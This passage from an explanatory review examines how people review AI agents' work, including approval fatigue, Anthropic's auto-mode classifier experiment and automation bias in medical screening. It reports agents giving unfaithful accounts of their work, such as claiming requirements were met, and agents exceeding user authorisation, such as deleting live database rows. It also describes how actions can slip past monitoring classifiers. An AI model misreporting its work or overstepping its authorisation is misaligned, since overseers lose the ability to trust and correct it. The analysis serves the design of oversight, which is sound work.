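The reported percentages and averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a detection rate of 54%. The small gain in accuracy therefore came from those two judgements being correct answers that people had rejected when using the old interface.

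Confidence did change with the new interface. With the old one, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 on average, while those who accepted a right answer gave about 5. With the new one, the averages were 4.8 for wrong answers and 4.7 for right ones. An organisation using the old interface could have caught some of the errors by sending low-confidence approvals for a second check. In this small sample, that would not have worked with the new interface.

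Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick. Participants also tended to check things with clear answers, such as the arithmetic, and then missed an error elsewhere. In the new interface's defence, many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which could have hidden a difference between the two displays. People are less likely to redo the task at work, though, and would then depend more on the ticks.

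### Comparing one source with another

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from a different display. Their program, Trace2Flow, turns the record of a completed run into a diagram with a node for each operation and lines showing where the data went. A reviewer can open a node to see its inputs and outputs, or run that operation again.

Twenty regular users of AI agents completed 46 review sessions between them. In each session, a participant read a workplace scenario and a prompt, watched a replay of an agent doing the task, and judged whether it had succeeded. In the chat condition, participants had the prompt, a progress list and the final output. In the workflow condition, they also had the diagram. They judged correctly in 7 of 23 chat sessions (30%) and 15 of 23 workflow sessions (65%).

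The size of the benefit depended on the kind of error. In one task, the agent was supposed to post relevant news articles to a messaging channel and save the rest in a spreadsheet, but the prompt swapped the two groups. One of six participants noticed the error in the chat condition, compared with five of six with the diagram, which showed the articles going to the wrong places. Because the agent had followed the prompt, reviewers could catch the error only by comparing its actions with what the scenario required.

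In another task, the agent had to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but never used them to filter out the old ones. Nobody in the chat condition caught this, and only two of the six people with the diagram did, even though the error was visible there as a missing connection to the filtering step.

How people checked seems to have mattered at least as much as what they were shown. The table shows how many sessions ended in a correct judgement for each way of checking.

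| Method of checking | Chat | Workflow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check observed | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |
| Output only | 1 of 10 | – | 1 of 10 |
| Diagram only | – | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Output and diagram, without comparing sources | – | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Cross-checking sources against each other | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 | 17 of 23 |

Cross-checking included comparing the prompt with the output, or rerunning a step and comparing its result with the final one. One participant who didn't do this reviewed an agent's screening of three CVs. They saw three entries in the final spreadsheet, one marked as a fit, and assumed that the task had worked, although the right number of rows is little evidence that the assessments in them are right.

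Cross-checkers did fairly well even without the diagram, so the diagram may have helped partly by giving people something to compare the output with. But participants chose their own methods, and those who cross-checked may have been more careful to begin with or may already have suspected something. So telling everyone to cross-check might not produce the same success rate.

The 65% also shouldn't be read as a general measure of good reviewing, because every run in the study contained an error and so the study could not measure the false-alarm rate. The third Magentic-UI study avoided this problem by making half of its answers correct.

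The two studies are compatible if a display helps mainly by adding evidence that reviewers lacked. Wu and colleagues' chat condition offered little information about the process, and the diagram added a lot. Users of the original Magentic-UI display already had the full log and the web, and the new interface mostly rearranged the agent's account of its work. The tasks and participants also differed, so this is only one possible explanation. Still, it suggests checking whether a proposed display would show reviewers anything that could contradict the agent.

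### Keeping an approval attached to a version

A reviewer can find every error and still fail to prevent harm if somebody then uses a version other than the corrected one. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal considered a petition full of false citations. The lawyer said that AI software had written the first draft and that he had checked it and removed the false citations. He said he had then worked from the wrong file and submitted the original draft.

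This is only his account, and the court did not accept it as an excuse and referred him to the Florida Bar. It also noted that the version he said he had meant to file omitted law, settled since at least 1979, that defeated his argument. So even on his account, checking the citations in the draft had not revealed the omission.

Software can prevent the filing mistake by tying each approval to the exact contents the reviewer approved. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for coordinating coding agents, treats an approval as a single-use receipt that records who approved which action, on what target and version, within what scope, and when. Before acting, the software checks that this person may approve such actions, that the target and version match the current ones, that the action is within scope, and that the receipt is unused and still in date. Changing the code after approval invalidates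 the receipt, even if the file name and the purpose of the change stay the same. An approval for a test system doesn't authorise the same action on the live one.

*Beyond Object Validation* (2026) adds that there are different kinds of approval. An expert may confirm that the formulas in a report are right without agreeing to send the report to a client. The paper therefore proposes recording the type of decision and the approver's role, along with a hash of the approved file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do.

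The evidence shown to a reviewer should also match the version awaiting approval. In one AgentSWE case, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required results on both development cases, but the final file differed from every version the agent had run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a single report can combine several steps and refer to different files or earlier states. Each sentence could then be true of some version even if the whole report is not true of the one awaiting approval.

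If the developer's command refers to "the database in the configuration file", someone could change the address in that file without changing the command, so the approval should cover the address as well. But the more an approval covers, the more often a trivial change will cancel it, and frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. A matching hash establishes only that the computer is about to run what she approved, not that the command is correct.

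### A false input that the reviewer also sees

In the CV-screening task from Wu and colleagues' study, the job required a candidate based in Europe, and the agent accepted a fictional place as European. The diagram helped little, with three of six participants catching the error when they had it and two of six when they didn't. It could show that the agent had read the CV and assessed the location, but a reviewer still had to question whether the place was real.

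A reviewer might recognise a fictional place or look it up. But suppose the CV had instead listed Lisbon, and the candidate had never lived there. The agent would correctly conclude that Lisbon is in Europe. Its summary would be faithful to the CV, the log would show a proper assessment, and a reviewer who opened the original CV would find Lisbon there. A specification display could put a green tick next to the location requirement and link it to the right line. If the reviewer cross-checked all of these, they would agree, as with the wrong database address in the configuration file.

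Hopkins describes a court case, *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, in which someone filed AI-generated transcripts bearing a real court transcriber's name, registration number and signature. A reviewer checking a summary of the case against those transcripts could have confirmed every quotation. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber, who had neither transcribed nor certified the documents.

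## Attention across many approvals

When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their new display, each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. A developer supervising a coding agent may see a hundred approval requests in a day and may go weeks without seeing a harmful one. These conditions make her worse at catching errors for two separate reasons. Her scrutiny may fall over a long run of similar requests, which is known as approval fatigue. People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even when they have just started reviewing.

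### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists study rare errors with visual search tasks, in which participants report whether each image in a series contains a target, such as a knife in an X-rayed bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Training doesn't remove the effect, which also appears in radiologists and airport security officers.

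In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People wanted much more evidence before reporting a target (a stricter criterion). The shift was 1.8 on a scale where 0.8 usually counts as a large effect. Their ability to tell targets from everything else (sensitivity) showed no clear change.

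A screener can miss more knives without getting worse at recognizing them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a screener with a loose criterion misses 10% of knives and raises false alarms on 11% of harmless bags. Under the standard model of such decisions, if the same screener required stronger evidence before flagging a bag, they could miss 40% of knives and raise false alarms on about 1.2% of harmless bags. If 100 bags in 10,000 contain a knife, the loose criterion produces about 1,100 mistakes and the stricter one about 160. The stricter criterion is therefore sensible if all mistakes are equally bad, but not if a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it is with knives and deleted databases.

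People may also stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. This may be compatible with the change of criterion, because someone whose mind has drifted will probably give the usual answer, "nothing there", and in the totals that looks much like demanding more evidence.

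Feedback seems to make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger change of criterion in studies that told participants after every trial whether they were right, perhaps because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. A developer gets similar feedback when she approves a command and the agent carries on without trouble. Her feedback can also be false, since a harmful deletion may go unnoticed for weeks.

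The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies found bigger effects, which can be a sign that journals published only the striking results. Caruso and colleagues also couldn't get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

Older research on vigilance, meaning sustained attention to a dull task, also found that people detect rare signals less often. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were brief, whereas a screener's image stays in view until she moves on. An approval box stays in view too. The more likely problem is that repeated approval becomes a habit. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people handle routine decisions with quick, automatic thinking and don't easily switch to slow analysis mid-task.

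None of this research involved approval boxes, though, and understanding a database command isn't much like finding a knife in a picture.

### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve commands by default. In a newer setting called auto mode, a classifier (here, a language model that allows or blocks each action) makes most of those decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company tested approval boxes before making auto mode the default in August.

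A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of them (89%). The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and the classifier's stayed flat.

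Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the decline compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late, rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when each tester would see the command, and the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may include more people who clicked quickly from the start. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% is what approval fatigue would produce.

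Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. Even if rotation had kept every tester as alert as those who met the command early, they would still have approved about five in six dangerous commands, so something other than tiredness must explain most of the misses. Testers may not have understood the command, or may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work.

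### Where people and the classifier both failed

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers blocked. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

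The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier stopped (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, and about 100 commands would have got past both checks instead of 110. Their failures were therefore correlated, which corresponds to a positive covariance in the formula for residual error. One plausible cause is that some of the commands looked harmless to both people and the classifier.

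The 5.2% rate rests on only six cases. If eleven more testers had objected to commands in that group, the difference would have disappeared. The 95% confidence interval around 5.2% runs from about 2% to 11%, which excludes 14.6%, so the gap is probably not due to chance under the usual assumptions, which treat each tester's command as separate evidence. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 116 misses might nearly all involve one or two of them, and the low human detection rate might be specific to those commands.

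In this experiment, the correlation also made little practical difference, because the testers caught so few commands of any kind. Putting the testers behind the classifier would have reduced the dangerous commands that got through from 116 to 110, or to about 100 if the two checks had failed independently. Putting the classifier behind the testers would have reduced them from 910 to 110. These figures assume that people behave the same way when they know about the other check. They might relax because the classifier is there, or concentrate better because it leaves them fewer prompts.

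### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial reason to want this result. It says in the same article that customers who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The figures it chose to publish don't include how often testers rejected harmless commands, so readers can't tell how much of the 13.6% was real detection. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, their 5% detection rate after 50 prompts was barely better than rejecting commands at random.

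The environment was artificial, and the testers weren't protecting their own work. Someone whose own customer records are at risk has more reason to read the command. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* gives some support for this from visual search, where larger rewards for finding rare targets made people faster and more accurate at it. Rarity still affected performance more than reward did when the two conflicted, so having something at stake might raise the detection rate without making it high. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

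Two independent studies come closest to a replication, although neither was designed as one. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made twelve approval decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, they stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on each action separately stopped about 60% of these seven.

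Both rates are far above 13.6%, and both studies had a much higher proportion of bad requests and much shorter sessions than Anthropic's. This is consistent with the visual search research. But the people, the actions and the dangers also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to rarity.

Yan's study also tempers the case for the classifier. Participants whose agent had an automated reviewer had about 54% of the overreach blocked, slightly less than those who approved every action themselves. That difference is well within the study's margin of error and far smaller than the gap between 89% and 13.6%.

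The software developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He notes that auto mode's classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asks for more independent confirmation. He worries most about attacks that look like routine work, such as instructions for running a program's tests that first fetch a malicious package. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent these attacks, and prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could be used to do harm.

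### What approval rates measure

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that people barely check commands but check plans carefully.

Neither rate measures detection, because neither shows how many of the prompts or plans were harmful. Suppose 10,000 prompts include ten dangerous commands and a user rejects 300. The approval rate is 97% whether the user rejected all ten dangerous commands or none of them. A reviewer who rejected only those ten would approve 99.9%. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI reports that an automated reviewer for its own coding agent approves around 99% of the actions it examines, a rate that fatigue does not explain.

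A user may also reject a safe plan because she wants a simpler design or has just thought of another feature. Still, the 39% figure suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them.

Better evidence of approval fatigue comes from people who switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 48% of active command-line users have written rules that allow all or nearly all shell commands. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 user reports it examined about agents and file systems. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

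The same paper attributes 31 reports to prompts that didn't show what a command would do. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file could contain anything. Even an alert reviewer may have no way to tell from the prompt whether running it is safe.

A history of approvals is a poor guide to what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that used those approvals to decide which requests no longer need review would treat a tired user's clicks as her considered preferences.

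Anthropic has also compared outcomes in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures measure harm more directly than an approval rate does. But users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their projects could account for some of the gap. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and a language model graded the harm.

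### What the classifier misses

The classifier's 89% comes from commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports a harder test on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine, but with a sample this small the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

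Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. They are not a random sample of the agent's mistakes, because they exclude those that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The developer in the database example could resolve such a doubt at once, because she knows what she meant.

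The classifier has its own advantage because it doesn't receive the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes them so that the agent can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and also removes the results of the agent's actions, which might contain hostile instructions. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions themselves, so it sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

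Anthropic could catch more by accepting more false alarms. The classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first stage flags, which cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%.

Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without sending the edits to the classifier, on the grounds that the user can review them later. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, found a miss rate significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported, and traced much of the difference to these unchecked edits. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests, so it doesn't give a miss rate for everyday use, but it does show that actions can bypass a check even when the check is good at judging the actions sent to it.

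Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August it reported that people had stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, but it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the result if a person who reads three important changes a day does much better than one who clicks through fifty prompts. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

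### When there is more work than reviewers can read

Answering a permission prompt takes seconds, but reviewing finished code takes much longer. Because of AI, the amount of code has grown faster than the number of people available to read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

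The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a substantive human review, which He and colleagues define as one that includes a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and to have approved the extra pull requests without it. However, a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing to criticise may also approve without comment.

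If human review had been stopping a large number of defects, this should have hurt the company. But the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a bad change, fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

This counts against the simple story that quality collapses as human attention declines. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or people may have skipped mostly the safe changes. Human review may also never have prevented many reverts. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. The revert rate misses defects that nobody has noticed and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The data also come from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and unusual enthusiasm for them.

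Review has thinned at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes made with AI and 46% for the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review.

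### Ways to ask people less

The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated this, assuming that each prompt in a session makes the next approval more likely. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered.

Asking the user about fewer actions helps only if those actions include enough of the harmful ones. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful. If the software asks about all of them and the user stops 14% of the harmful ones, as in Anthropic's experiment, she stops 0.7 harmful actions on average. If it asks about only 50 actions, four of them harmful, and she stops 45% of the harmful ones, as Hossain and colleagues' participants did with an ordinary prompt, she stops 1.8. But if the 50 include only one harmful action, she stops 0.45, fewer than when the software asks about everything.

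Yan tested one way to reduce the number of prompts. Some participants set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting things or spending money. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but these participants stopped about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved every action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then they approved most of the resulting prompts. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

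Another option is to group many small approvals into one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for a single decision on a plan instead of one for every step. People do seem to engage with plans, since they reject 39% of them in Claude Code. But the harm may come from a step that departs from the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers assume the agent will do what its plan says.

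Grouping can also reveal harms that reviewers miss when they approve each step separately. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the two steps. The researchers built an approval prompt that repeats the user's original restriction and states the combined effect of the steps so far. Participants with this prompt approved 24% of unsafe requests, compared with 55% for the conventional one.

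Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log with the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the log and the fuller prompt could be chance. Decisions with the fuller prompt also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16. Someone facing a hundred prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and might well start skimming again. Reviewers therefore need both better prompts and fewer of them.

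Risk-based selection is the usual way to decide which approval prompts to keep. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version in which the software blocks actions that are always forbidden, allows those that are plainly low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone could undo them and how much damage they could do. If the software wrongly classes a dangerous action as low-risk, it will allow the action without asking anyone.

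Automated review saves the most human attention, since most actions need none. It also works on finished code. OpenAI reports that its automated code reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that its cloud agent writes entirely by itself, and that authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments. This is decent evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure what the reviewer misses. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, so many people will soon rely on this kind of check for work unrelated to code.

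An organisation that uses a classifier still has to decide what its reviewers should check. If they check the commands the classifier has allowed, they will be looking for rarer errors than before, and people are worst at catching errors when errors are rare. A classifier that stops 89% of dangerous commands makes them about nine times rarer among the commands that remain.

People are much better suited to reviewing what the classifier has blocked instead. With ten dangerous actions in 10,000, and the miss and false-alarm rates that Anthropic reported in March, the classifier would block about 48 actions, of which about eight would be dangerous. One in six is frequent enough to keep a reviewer attentive. But reviewing blocked actions only corrects false alarms, and the two dangerous actions that the classifier allowed would still go ahead.

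Anthropic's advice about high-stakes changes amounts to a third arrangement, in which people review certain kinds of action regardless of what the classifier decides. The developer would see no prompt when the agent reads a file or runs a test, but would always see one when a command could change the live customer database.

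## Skill and independent judgement

Suppose the developer has only three approval boxes to answer today and reads each one slowly. She can still approve a harmful command if she doesn't know enough about databases to recognise it. Even if she does know enough, she can accept the command because the agent proposed it.

Human review assumes that the reviewer could find the error unaided and that seeing the system's answer doesn't change her judgement. Researchers can separate these assumptions by giving the same people the same cases with and without the system's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, describes a small study that did this. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without prompts from an AI tool. On the cases where the tool missed a cancer, their median detection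 rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the tool.

The typical reader missed about 29% of these cancers unaided and about 61% with the tool. The 29% reflects difficult images and the limits of the readers' skill, and the tool's influence added the other 32 percentage points. A hospital that tested its readers without the tool would put 29% into the residual error formula when it should use 61%. However, the researchers deliberately filled the set with cases the tool got wrong, so its influence may be weaker in ordinary screening.

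### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong. An unmarked image can have the same effect as a wrong suggestion, and seems to have had it on those ten readers. Anchoring is the tendency to favour the first answer a person sees. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as people being more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own.

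A reviewer can avoid anchoring on the system's answer by making up her mind before she looks at it. She may still show automation bias by abandoning a correct judgement after she sees the answer.

Neither problem is unique to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, readers were more sceptical of the AI. When the first reading of a mammogram was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

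### Wrong advice in controlled studies

An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced the most dramatic figures in Sánchez's review. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with working alone, so the drop combines the loss of a helpful suggestion with the harm of a misleading one.

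Newer trials use language models and written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference works. Half the physicians had unaltered recommendations, and the other half had recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in gave average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% to the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% to the group with errors.

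The 73.3% is an average over all six cases, three with good advice and three with bad. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with good advice, the errors lowered the second group's average on the other three by about 23 points. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course clearly didn't fully protect them from bad advice, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether it helped.

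This trial had no group working without AI either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure unaided accuracy. Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

A reviewer can also interpret a case correctly and still approve the wrong action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified breast images and recommended what to do for each patient, sometimes with a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow the estimate. A test of image reading alone would not have detected this.

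Other studies are more reassuring. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76 of them, so skilled readers can overrule an AI. That count excludes any errors they made by following the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot assessed some real patients before they saw the doctor. The doctors' notes on those patients were statistically indistinguishable from their notes on the others, which is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot. But the trial tested for a general shift in the notes, which a few harmful errors might not produce.

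### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

When a doctor and an AI system give the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have copied it or may have found the case hard for the same reasons. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to tell these apart. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but the doctors saw the suggestions in only some of them.

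When the assistant was wrong and the doctor could see its suggestion, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched the error 55.8% of the time, after statistical adjustment. When the doctor couldn't see the suggestion, the figure was 38.8%. On these figures, hiding the assistant's answers would have prevented only about 30% of the matches, because the other 70% would have happened without its influence.

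The 17-point difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a slight protective effect to a very large harmful one. It's also specific to hard cases, in which doctors make many errors unaided. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include the correct diagnosis among their three choices, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, although the unaided doctors had no reference works to consult. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

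### A screening trial with a different division of work

The best evidence in favour of people and AI working together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that randomised more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists read every examination in the control group. In the other group, an AI program scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also gave the radiologists decision support.

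Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The final analysis counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that the readers missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presented this as a 12% reduction, but Sánchez gives a confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial shows that interval cancers didn't become much more common with AI, which was the main worry, but not whether they became rarer. It didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

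This arrangement differs from an approval box in ways that probably matter. A radiologist reads every examination, so a low score from the program never clears a woman by itself. The program mainly selects the examinations where a second reader would be most useful. Because the radiologists still read images all day, they keep practising the skill the check depends on.

The weak point is a cancer with a low score, because only one radiologist sees it. In a retrospective study of the program version used in MASAI, 87% of screen-detected cancers scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. The program was therefore much better at flagging cancers that people were already finding than those they had missed. MASAI's results were good despite this correlated failure.

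### Bainbridge's irony

MASAI's radiologists kept doing the task themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered what happens to people who stop doing a task and supervise a machine instead.

An operator who controls a process by hand gets constant practice and always knows what state the process is in. Once a machine handles the routine work, she loses both. Designers still expect her to take over in situations the machine can't handle. These tend to be unusual and difficult, so she needs more skill than before but has had less practice. Improving the machine makes this worse, because she intervenes less often and gets even less practice.

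Mitchell and colleagues warn that someone who uses an AI agent to learn a new task may never acquire the skills needed to supervise the agent. Experts can also lack these skills outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer supervises an agent writing in a language she doesn't know.

If Bainbridge is right, the reviewer's miss rate can change over time. A company might measure an acceptable rate when it introduces the system, then see it rise because the system works well.

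### Whether endoscopists lost their skill

Colonoscopy allows a direct test of whether relying on detection software erodes skill. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the software analyses the video and highlights possible growths. If relying on it erodes skill, doctors should find fewer adenomas when they later work without it.

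In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

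The study had no control group, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time. Once the software was in routine use, the patients doctors still examined without it may have differed from earlier patients in ways that the statistical adjustment didn't capture. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a short commentary, also urges caution.

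In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) addressed the question more directly with a prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

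| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
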